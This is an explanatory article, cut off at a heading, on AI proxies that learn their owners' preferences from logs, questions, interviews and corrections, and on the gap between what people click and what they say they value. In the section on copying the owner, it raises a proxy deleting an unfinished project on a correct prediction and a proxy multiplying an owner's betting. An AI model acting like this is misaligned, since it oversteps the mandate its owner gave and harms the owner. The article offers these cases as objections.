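Gwern expects lifelogging to reveal little about deeper preferences because of what he calls a "curse of exploration". People spend little time doing unusual things, and in ordinary life they don't answer strange hypothetical questions or think hard about what they want. Recording a thousand breakfasts won't show whether someone would give up a well-paid job on principle, but a short questionnaire might. He mentions the "36 questions to fall in love", a list of personal questions that can bring out surprising things that never came up before.

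He also suspects that people's main differences in personality and moral values are fairly simple to describe, perhaps in a few thousand bits. If so, a model doesn't need millions of words from its owner, as long as the words it gets reveal those differences. He still thinks lifelogging could give a new proxy a quick start and keep it up to date with little effort from the owner.

Some of the evidence above supports him. For the users whom Zaman and Garimella's model eventually classified correctly, it typically settled on the right gender and country within the first 5 percent of their messages, the smallest portion tested. More months of chat added little. Elsaghbini's results also suggest that browsing is predictable largely because it is repetitive. Neither study measured values, so they are better evidence that daily life is repetitive than that it hides what people care about.

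Other results suggest that the record can stay informative for longer. The typical user's age became clear only after 70 percent of their messages. Users also kept disclosing personal information, with an average of 52 percent of the flagged messages in the first half of their histories and 48 percent in the second. This is probably because people keep bringing new problems to a chatbot, while a feed mostly shows them more of the same. A long record will sometimes include a lost job, a sick parent or a quarrel with a friend, and how someone behaved then may show more about their values than any answer about an imaginary case. But such events are rare, and the proxy can't choose when they happen.

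### Choosing the most useful question

Active elicitation means putting chosen questions to the person in order to learn what the passive record doesn't show. A simple rule is to ask the question whose answer the model is least able to predict. For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of "yes". It is 1 bit when *p* is 50 percent and falls to 0 when the answer is certain.

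Suppose a proxy's owner reads an article about the town council every evening. The proxy considers it equally likely that she cares about how the town is run or that she just enjoys the gossip. It can ask her one of three questions.

| Question | "Yes" if she cares | "Yes" if she likes gossip | Uncertainty (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will you read about the council tomorrow? | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0 |
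| Would you give up a Saturday to campaign for a new library? | 80% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Will you drink coffee rather than tea tomorrow? | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |

The first question wastes her time because the proxy can already predict the answer from the log. The answers to the other two are equally uncertain, but only the library question helps. A "yes" would raise the probability that she cares from 50 to 80 percent, while her choice of drink has nothing to do with the council. A better rule takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts what would remain if the proxy already knew the right explanation. The result is 1 − H(0.8) = 0.28 bits for the library question and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the coffee question.

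Questions become even more efficient when each one depends on the answer to the last. Suppose the highest monthly price the owner would pay for a news subscription is somewhere between $0 and $64. The proxy can first ask about $32, then about $48 if she says yes or $16 if she says no, and so on. Six answers narrow the price down to a range of $1. A passive record of her responses to offers at random prices would need more than a hundred offers to get equally close on average. The advantage is usually smaller in practice, because people are inconsistent and may not know what they would pay.

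The method also works only if the proxy's candidate explanations include the right one. If the owner reads about the council because her sister sits on it, the library question won't reveal that, though an open question probably would. Gwern uses a prompt that partly addresses this by having a language model generate many questions, write several answers the person might give to each, and then choose the most interesting question. He finds some of the questions so demanding that he has to take a break after answering.

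### Learning from corrections

A proxy can also learn from being corrected. Gwern refers to DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method Ross and colleagues published in 2010 for learning to imitate an expert. Ordinary imitation trains a model only on situations the expert got into. A mistake may put the model in a situation the expert never faced, where another mistake is more likely.

Suppose a proxy accepts a speaking invitation that its owner would have declined, and the organizer then asks about flights and the title of the talk. The owner always declines such invitations, so her log contains no replies to these questions for the proxy to imitate.

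Mistakes like this can add up quickly. A proxy with a 1% chance of a mistake on each familiar step will average one mistake per hundred steps if it recovers each time. If its first mistake instead leaves it in unfamiliar situations where it gets everything wrong, it will average about 37.

DAgger starts with a model trained on the expert's own record. The model then acts, and the expert labels the situations it reaches with the action they would have taken. The system adds these labels to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats. In the example, the owner would tell the proxy to apologize and withdraw from the event, and the next version would have at least one example of how she gets out of a commitment. Over many rounds, the training data comes to include the situations that the proxy's own behavior leads to.

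Every label takes some of the owner's time and close attention. If she approves a plausible draft without reading it properly, the proxy learns the wrong lesson from her apparent consent. It is also better to correct a draft than a sent email. Gwern hopes the questions and corrections will be frequent at first and then decline to a few hard ones a day.

### What five hundred answers add

Answers may be much more informative than daily life, but the Funhouse Mirrors study by Peng and colleagues gives reason to doubt that models of people who have answered hundreds of questions predict those people well. It compared 1,784 people with models of them on 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

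The twins drew on answers about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. When the researchers gave the model only the 14 answers about demographics, such as age, income and political party, average accuracy fell from 0.748 to 0.746, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Correlation fell more, from 0.197 to 0.145.

Peng and colleagues explain how digital twins can get better at ranking people without predicting each person's answers more accurately. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Twins based on the full data might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but correctly show which person feels less in control.

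The researchers identified five ways in which the twins distorted the people they were modeled on:

- They were not individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
- They relied on stereotypes, and came closer to the demographics-only twins than to the real people.
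- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
- They had a characteristic ideology. They were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less bothered by targeted advertising.
- They were too rational and knew too much, with near-perfect answers to factual questions that people often got wrong.

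A better language model might reduce some of these problems, but the best of the other models and settings that Peng's team tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised the correlation only to 0.232. The team also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, together with those people's full survey data. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers therefore seem to contain limited information about these outcomes.

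This weakens Gwern's argument less than it seems to, because everyone answered the same standard questions, not ones chosen to resolve what was uncertain about a particular person. Replacing all the answers with a summary about a tenth as long also made little difference, which suggests that many of them were redundant. Asking many questions doesn't guarantee learning much, but the study did not test whether a few well-chosen ones would do better.

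### Models built from two-hour interviews

Interviews have given better results. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script from an existing research project, beginning with the person's life story, and made up follow-up questions as it went. When someone said they had enjoyed nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about trails they remembered.

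Afterwards, the participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took a personality test. They also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so that the researchers could see how consistent each person was. In a 2026 revision, the researchers reran the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it different information about each person.

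| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Error on personality (1–5 scale) | Error on games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

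On the survey, the two-hour interview closed nearly half of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographics and the person's own consistency. When the researchers removed a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent, so the equivalent of 24 minutes of talk provided about three quarters of the improvement. This fits Gwern's view that a small amount of the right material helps a lot, and it means that interviews, like logs, have diminishing returns.

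The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, so the model seldom just repeated an answer.

The games are an important exception, because neither the interviews nor the surveys helped predict what people did with real money, and no version predicted this clearly better than the group average did. People were fairly consistent in these games, so chance alone doesn't explain the failure. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how those values affect behavior when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding observed behavior,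 such as a record of the person's computer use, which might supply information about these decisions that questions miss.

The 2026 results show that the findings hold with another model, but they come from the same participants as the 2024 version, so they do not replicate the findings with new people. Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

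### Why the two studies differ

The two studies score predictions differently. If someone answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the model predicts 6, Peng and colleagues score the prediction at 0.83. Park and colleagues give credit on the survey only if the model picks the same option. Partial credit raises scores even for poor predictions, which is why random answers score 0.629 in Peng's study and only about 0.35 in Park's. It also shrinks the possible gap between a good model's score and a poor one's.

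Correlations are even easier to misread. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and check whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. They point out that Park's team instead took one person at a time and compared answers across questions. The second method can produce a high correlation even if the model can't tell people apart. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than anxious, so a model that predicts the same typical profile for everyone will correlate quite well with most people's answers.

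This probably explains a puzzling result in the 2026 version. Predictions from demographics alone had a correlation of 0.73 for personality, though their average error was the same as that of predicting the group average every time. With interviews and surveys, the correlation was 0.86. Neither figure is comparable to the 0.56 from Facebook Likes, because that study measured differences between people.

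Accuracy scores also need to be compared with a baseline. The 2024 version of Park's study reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent, which is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency over two weeks. By the same measure, the interview-based model in the 2026 version scores 69.4 / 79.5 = 87 percent. But always predicting the group's most common answer scores 59.3 / 79.5 = 75 percent, so 75 of the 87 points require no knowledge of the individual.

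Dividing by consistency is reasonable in itself, since no model can be expected to match people more closely than they match themselves. For correlations, researchers correct for people's inconsistency by dividing by the square root of the retest correlation. Even if participants' answers in Peng's studies had correlated at only 0.5 with their own answers on a retest, this correction would raise the twins' correlation from 0.197 to only about 0.28 (0.197 / √0.5). People's inconsistency is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the twins' poor results.

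The most important difference is probably how far the model had to extrapolate from its data. In Park's study, the model with survey data had a person's answers to other questions from the same survey when it predicted the missing one. Someone's view on one kind of government spending is a good clue to their view on another. Peng's twins had to predict responses in new studies, often on subjects the original questions had hardly touched.

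Still, closeness and scoring don't explain everything. Park and colleagues tested for two of the distortions that Peng's team had found. Simulations given only demographics again resembled a generic model more than the individual, matching the generic model on 75 percent of answers and the person on 61 percent. Simulations given interviews and surveys matched the generic model on 64 percent and the person on 73 percent. They also agreed with the person slightly more often than with a demographic stereotype, but they remained as hyper-rational as before in the economic games. So good self-reports can make a model more like a particular person, at least on subjects close to what that person talked about.

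### From survey twins to proxies trained on logs

Survey twins show that a model can be given a lot of personal information and still predict little better than one given only a few demographic facts. A test of a proxy trained on a log should therefore compare it not only with a baseline of what most people click on, but also with a version given only the owner's age, gender, location and similar details.

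A log might work better than the twins' data did because it records actions in the same apps and situations where the proxy will have to predict the next action. In Park's terms, the proxy would be predicting like from like. LongNAP's advantage over general models in predicting people's phone use is consistent with this. That advantage may not carry over to unfamiliar decisions, where a proxy trained on clicks would have to go at least as far beyond its data as Peng's twins did. A log also mixes people's choices with the effects of what the platform showed them, a problem that surveys avoid by asking everyone the same questions.

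None of these studies compared a log with questions for the same people and the same decisions. A study could record a group for a month, then give one proxy of each person the log alone and another the log plus the answers to half an hour of questions chosen for that person. Both proxies would predict ordinary clicks and decisions the person had never faced, some with real money at stake. If Gwern is right, the questions should help little with the clicks and a lot with the unfamiliar decisions. The economic games suggest that questions might help less when money is involved, because the participants had talked about themselves for two hours and the model still couldn't predict how much they would share.

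## The gap between recorded choices and stated values

The gap between recorded choices and stated values is the difference between what a person's log shows them choosing and what they say they want when asked. For example, someone may say in a survey that they want serious, accurate news and then spend the evening opening celebrity stories. This doesn't prove that the person lied or lacked willpower, because choices alone can't establish what someone prefers. A gap can arise in at least four ways, which have very different implications for a proxy that learns from the log.

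### Four sources of the gap

A person's recorded choices may differ from their stated values because the feed offered little of what they value. Suppose a woman says she cares most about local news, but her feed shows her 2 local stories among 200 posts. She opens both, but most of the posts she opens that evening are about other things. Her choices are consistent with what she said, and the apparent gap comes from what the feed showed her.

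The person may have given in to an impulse. A man sits down to read a long article about pension reform, notices a clip of someone falling off a boat, and watches similar clips for forty minutes. He would not have chosen to do this beforehand, and he is annoyed with himself afterwards.

A person's account of their values may be wrong, either because they polished it to make a good impression or because they are sincerely mistaken. A woman who says she loves foreign documentaries may be remembering two that moved her and forgetting the ten she abandoned after 15 minutes.

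A stated preference may also be true in general even though a particular choice depended on the situation. Suppose a commuter says in a survey that he prefers long investigations to short summaries. He opens summaries on the bus, when he has six minutes until his stop, and reads the investigations on Sunday. His answer was true, but the survey didn't cover what he reads on the bus.

These explanations predict different effects when circumstances change. More local stories in the feed would close the first woman's gap, and a time limit that the man set in advance would probably narrow his. Neither change would do much to narrow the documentary lover's gap. The commuter's gap would disappear if someone looked only at his Sundays. Most studies measure the size of the gap without changing the circumstances, so they can rarely show how much each source contributes.

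### Stated interests and clicks in a news app

One mobile news app asks its readers which categories of news interest them and also logs what they open. Woojin Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the two for the first six months of 2026. For 77 percent of the 698 readers with both a profile and usable clicks, the most-clicked category was among their stated interests.

Much of that apparently close agreement would occur by chance. When Park gave each reader another reader's list of interests, 62 percent still matched. Random lists of the same length, drawn according to how often readers chose each category, matched 55 percent of the time. Chance agreement was probably this high because a single category accounted for 69 percent of all clicks, so any list that included it would often match.

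Park also used a stricter measure, the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of categories two lists have in common by the number of different categories on either list:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Here *A* is the reader's stated interests and *B* is the three categories they clicked most, or all of them if they clicked on fewer than three. Suppose a reader lists politics, science, health and sport, but clicks mostly on politics, crime and celebrities. The lists share one of six categories, so the overlap is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the reader clicks politics most, they still count as a match on the first measure.

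The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for the two kinds of chance list. Stated interests therefore reflect some of what people read but omit a good deal of it.

Some of the low overlap comes from how it is measured. A reader who lists ten categories and clicks mostly on three of them scores only 0.30, even though all three favorites are on the list. Short click histories also lower the score. Among the one-third of readers whose lists and clicks differed most, the typical reader had clicked twice, so at most two categories could match. The average was higher, at 0.30, among readers with at least five clicks.

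Readers seem to stay closer to their stated interests when they go looking for a subject than when the app puts stories in front of them. About 65 percent of clicks came through the app's headline sections and 14 percent through category tabs, where readers go to look for a subject. The profiles give each category a weight, and the category that a reader clicked most had an average weight of 0.20 for clicks from the tabs and 0.12 for clicks from the headlines. Park's data can't show that the headlines caused the difference, and choosing a tab is a little like stating an interest.

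The app kept only the latest version of each profile, so if some readers updated their interests to match what they were reading, the gap would look smaller than it was. The log also shows that someone opened an article, but not whether they read it.

### Choosing a feed for an imagined person

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) measured participants' stated preferences and their choices in one sitting. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages and hyper-partisan sites.

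Participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds, without the same time pressure, and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts. In the one-minute feed, however, they had engaged with high-quality posts no more than with the others.

The researchers counted a gap whenever someone had engaged with a kind of low-quality news and then gave it no more than one coin. They interviewed 20 people with such a gap. Each interviewee picked one of three imagined users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and described the values that should guide this person's feed. The interviewee then built the feed from 15 posts, ranking some and discarding others.

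Most interviewees emphasized accuracy and a balance of views, and they put trustworthy sources near the top of their feeds. Kim's group compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The interviewees' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, but they mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as that ranking did. A preference for quality therefore did not lead to one-sided feeds.

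The researchers used imagined people so that participants would feel less pressure to give respectable answers about their own habits. However, people may make more high-minded choices for someone else than for themselves. For example, a student might choose a fact-check for an imaginary eighteen-year-old but prefer memes on her own phone.

The study cannot show how common the gap is, because it interviewed only 20 young adults and excluded people without a gap. It excluded only four people for that reason, but the threshold for a gap was low. Someone who spreads ten coins almost evenly over eight posts gives most posts one coin each, so a single tap on a conspiracy post could count as a gap.

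### How the ranking of a feed adds to the gap

On a real platform, a person's choices also depend on what the ranking system puts at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets of the personalized timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

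Overall, users rated the personalized tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher, a difference that hardly anyone would notice, but they rated the personalized political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the personalized timeline. So, at least for politics, the timeline that people spent more time on did not match what users said they wanted.

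Anger may explain part of this. Political tweets in the personalized timeline expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and users felt angrier after reading them. Milli's group did not record which tweets these users engaged with, so the study compares the platform's predictions with people's statements. The result still matters for a log of choices, because a ranking system has already selected many of the items the person saw for their likelihood of provoking a response.

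The researchers also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the personalized one, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the personalized timeline. Kim's interviewees built more balanced feeds, but they were choosing for someone else from a deliberately mixed set of posts, while Milli's participants were judging tweets from their own timelines. People may sincerely favor balance as a principle but like it less when they see the particular tweets.

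In an experiment that Northwestern University (2026) reported in May, researchers compared a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, and a "diversified" feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The experiment covered two months and about 20 million posts. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform about as much. A person who used it would therefore leave a log with fewer toxic posts than on the engagement feed, even though their values hadn't changed.

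### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for what people actually want to read and another for what they would ideally want to read. To train them, the researchers showed 52 news posts to 898 people, who rated how much they actually and ideally wanted to read each article. The participants also rated how likely they were to read each article now and how likely they were to save it for later.

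Both recommenders used the same "read now" and "save for later" ratings of 42 posts to predict what a person would think of ten others. The ratings therefore contained information about both temptations and ideals, but the models could separate the two only because the 898 people had also stated their ideals. An ordinary log doesn't include stated ideals, and it would probably contain less information overall, since it records taps and skips instead of careful ratings on a 100-point scale.

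In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts and then received a recommendation. The table compares the two recommenders for the 2,504 people to whom they would have recommended different articles.

| Outcome | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
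| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, including people who had turned it down, so the ratings don't come only from willing readers. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the other was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal. A log of this experiment would make the scandal article look like the better recommendation. It wouldn't show that readers felt the finance tips had been a better use of their time.

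Feeling better off was also self-reported, immediately after people read a single article, and nobody checked whether the finance tips saved anyone money. It is unclear how much ideals differed from person to person. Personalized predictions of ideals beat the single article with the highest average ideal rating by 3 points out of 100, while the gain for actual preferences was 7 points. Perhaps people's ideals were more alike than their actual preferences, or perhaps the ratings were less informative about ideals. In either case, a proxy that learns its owner's ideals this way may learn mostly what people in general think they ought to read.

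### How much use comes from weak self-control

Researchers have measured the contribution of impulse more directly than the other sources. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults (*Digital addiction*, 2026). An app on each participant's phone measured the time they spent in web browsers and on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube.

For three weeks the researchers paid people in one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than people who had not been paid, which suggests that part of the original use was habit.

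Another group received a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people could not easily cancel it on impulse. The tool was optional, but 89 percent used it, and the group's use of the apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, so at least some of them probably wanted to spend less time on these apps than they would without limits.

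Allcott and his coauthors combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The effect varied widely, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. In a survey at the start, about 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. A developer who attributed a third of everyone's social media use to self-control problems would badly misread many people.

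People can use an app more than they would like and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be on its own. Short-video feeds have also become much more common since 2020, so the share may be different today.

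### Why longer sessions can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. If the host assumes the guest enjoyed the chips and refills the bowl, the guest could end up worse off, though refilling a bowl of salad would be much safer.

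Their model treats a social media user as two systems that share control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones. With probability *p*, an item appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. Each item is worth *v* on average to system 2 until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth *W*.

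On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − *q*) items, and system 1 then adds another *p*/(1 − *p*). The expected length of a session is therefore

items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the expected benefit to system 2 is

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

A larger *p* makes the session longer and the benefit smaller, because every extra item takes time without helping system 2. A larger *q* also makes the session longer, but it increases the benefit as long as the items are worth more than the time they take.

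Suppose each item is worth 1.5 and takes time worth 1, so system 2 gains 0.5 per item until it loses interest. The table shows how the average session changes with the feed.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull | 0 | 9/10 | 10 | 5 |
| Moderate pull | 1/2 | 9/10 | 11 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 4/5 | 9/10 | 14 | 1 |
| Very strong pull | 5/6 | 9/10 | 15 | 0 |
| No pull, longer-lasting interest | 0 | 14/15 | 15 | 7.5 |

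The last two feeds in the table both produce sessions of 15 items, but one gives the user nothing and the other gives more than any other feed, so session length alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

If *p* rises above 5/6, a visit leaves the user worse off, so system 2 decides not to open the app, and average use drops from 15 items to zero. A platform that kept adjusting its feed to lengthen sessions would see them grow steadily until the user suddenly quit, and the longest sessions would bring the user no net benefit. The empty log would then make this user look like someone with no interest in the feed, although the first ten items would have been worth reading if it had been easier to stop.

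Gripping items are often better in other ways too, so impulsive appeal isn't always harmful. Suppose an item's value rises with its pull, so that *v* = 1.5 + *p*. As *p* increases from 0 to about 0.68, sessions grow from 10 to 12 items and the benefit almost doubles, from 5 to 9.7. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero at about 24 items. More use is therefore a good sign only until sessions reach about 12 items.

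Among other simplifications, the model assumes that all the items come from the same unchanging mix and that the user can predict how much an average visit will be worth. Treating system 2 as the real person is a normative assumption of a kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from any log. Many people would accept it for the man watching boat clips, but it seems less obvious for someone whose careful side never lets them relax.

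Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately assume that the platform only wants to help its users. They point out that a browser plug-in that reordered posts for the user would face the same difficulty if it learned only from the user's activity. A proxy that sells no advertisements could therefore make the same mistake as a platform that profits from the time users spend on it.

### What a proxy would inherit from the log

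The log stores only what the person did, so a model that learns to predict recorded choices learns the effects of the feed, the impulse and the situation together. In the 15-item session with a very strong pull, an average of five items come after the point where system 2 would have stopped, and the log doesn't mark them. If every item counts equally in training, a third of what the proxy learns about this person comes from choices they would rather not have made. That happens to be close to the 31 percent of use that Allcott's group attributed to self-control problems.

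The real proportion could be higher for a log that counts choices instead of minutes. Someone who spends an hour on one long article makes a single recorded choice, while an hour of eighteen-second clips produces 200. Weighting each choice by the time spent on it would correct some of this imbalance, but not the part that comes from the person spending more time on the clips than they wanted to.

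The proxy would also learn from choices its owner made to manage the feed. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) studied how users change their behavior to influence what a platform shows them later. A person may skip a celebrity story they would enjoy because they don't want fifty more like it. One of Kim's participants learned this after liking a conspiracy post and getting a flood of similar ones. A proxy trained on such skips would infer that its owner dislikes celebrity stories and leave them out of a weekend reading list, where opening one wouldn't affect the feed. These skips may still be better evidence of long-term wishes than ordinary clicks are, because the person was considering what they would see later.

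Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, suggest ways to shift an algorithm from people's "wants" (immediate rewards) toward their "shoulds" (long-term benefits). One is to observe behavior over a longer period. A proxy could give more weight to the newsletter its owner has returned to every week for a year than to whatever they tapped last night. Habits also last for years, though, so this would not remove them. Another is to train on people who make better decisions or are happier. That could work for a recommender, but a proxy trained this way would learn from people other than its owner.

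### When the statement is the worse guide

Stated values are still not a reliable correction for the log. Two of Kim's interviewees wanted to build educational and trustworthy feeds but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, so they ended up choosing the same kind of attention-grabbing posts as the engagement ranking. Their stated values were clear, but their picks would be poor examples for teaching a proxy what they meant by "trustworthy". Other interviewees doubted that everyone has stable preferences to state. One thought many users don't feel strongly about their feeds, and another said a person might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others.

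People also misjudge their own behavior. In the original paper on the screen-time experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how their current use forms future habits. When such a person says they will watch one video before bed, last month's log is a better guide than their statement to how many they will watch.

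How someone states a preference can matter as much as whether they state it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48 percent of the time and preferred the baseline 29 percent of the time. Participants who instead wrote structured statements of their preferences chose the resulting feed 33 percent of the time and the baseline 28 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A settings page where the owner types in a few preferences may therefore improve a proxy much less than a conversation would.

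Stated ideals can also leave out enjoyment. Khambatta's participants were more likely to read and like articles that matched their actual preferences than articles that matched their ideals. A proxy that picked everything by its owner's stated ideals might fill a free evening with articles the owner thinks they should read but doesn't.

The log is most useful for checking a statement when the person had a fair chance to act on it. If the documentary lover was shown sixty foreign documentaries during free evenings, started twelve and finished two, she is probably mistaken about how much she enjoys them. If her streaming service has shown her only three, the log is very weak evidence against her claim.

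## Whether a proxy should follow what its owner does, says or would endorse

When the log and the owner's statements disagree, neither is always the better guide, but a proxy that answers mail or spends money still has to act. Its developer can choose among three policies. The proxy can do what the owner would probably do, what the owner has told it to do, or what the owner would still endorse after thinking it over.

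One reader of Gwern's proposal asked what a guardian angel should do for a woman addicted to online sports betting. It could find her better odds, or treat the betting as a lapse and help her stop. The same reader asked about someone losing their faith or ending a marriage, who sometimes wants help staying committed and sometimes wants help leaving.

### Copying what the owner does

The argument for copying what owners do is that people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly, and that their behavior is the best evidence of how they would go on running them. A proxy that copies its owner therefore doesn't impose anyone else's idea of how the owner should live. It would place bets for a woman who gambles, and start accepting Sunday morning invitations for a man who has quietly stopped going to church.

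The main objection is that predicting an owner's behavior correctly doesn't give a proxy permission to act on the prediction. Another reader imagined a proxy that deletes an unfinished project because it correctly predicts that the owner will never finish it. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys (2026) acknowledge that for political proxies, too, knowing what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for them. The man may never go back to church, but he may still want to tell his family himself.

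Copying each decision can also produce a total that the owner would never have reached. If the woman places three $20 bets on a typical evening and loses 5 percent of her stakes on average, she loses $3. Gwern hopes a proxy will multiply his output by a hundred. A proxy that bet on a hundred times as many matches by her standards would lose her an average of $300 an evening. Her limited time has kept her losses down until now, but the log doesn't record that limit as a preference.

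### Obeying what the owner says

Unlike a click, an instruction is something the owner means the proxy to follow. If people are entitled to direct whoever acts for them, and nothing else in the record was meant as direction, the proxy should do as they say. It would refuse to place bets for a woman who had told it to stop her from betting. If a man had asked it two years ago to keep his Sundays free for church, it would keep declining Sunday invitations until he told it otherwise.

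But instructions leave things out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveler who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Instructions also contradict each other. On Tuesday the woman tells her proxy to block all betting, and on Saturday night she tells it to put $50 on a match. Her block is useless if a proxy always follows the latest instruction, but always following the earliest would hold the man to a faith he has left.

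Ellis and Huang tested how well people's instructions describe their preferences. They had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of gambles, then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 percent of these from the earlier choices, 71 percent from the instructions, and 65 percent with no information about the person. It needed only two of the more difficult earlier choices to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions. With instructions that Claude wrote from the person's earlier choices, accuracy was 73 percent, so the main problem seems to be that people find it hard to put their preferences into words.

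The test favors proxies that copy the person's behavior, because it counts a prediction as correct only if it matches what the person did next. If someone wrote "don't let me take long shots" and then took several, a proxy that followed that instruction would score badly.

Predictions based on the choices conflicted with those based on the instructions in about a quarter of cases. When Ellis and Huang gave the models both, Claude's predictions agreed with the instructions in 67 percent of its conflicts, and GPT-5.4's did in 49 percent. If a developer supplies both without deciding which should take priority, the priority will depend on which company's model the proxy runs on.

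### Acting on what the owner would endorse

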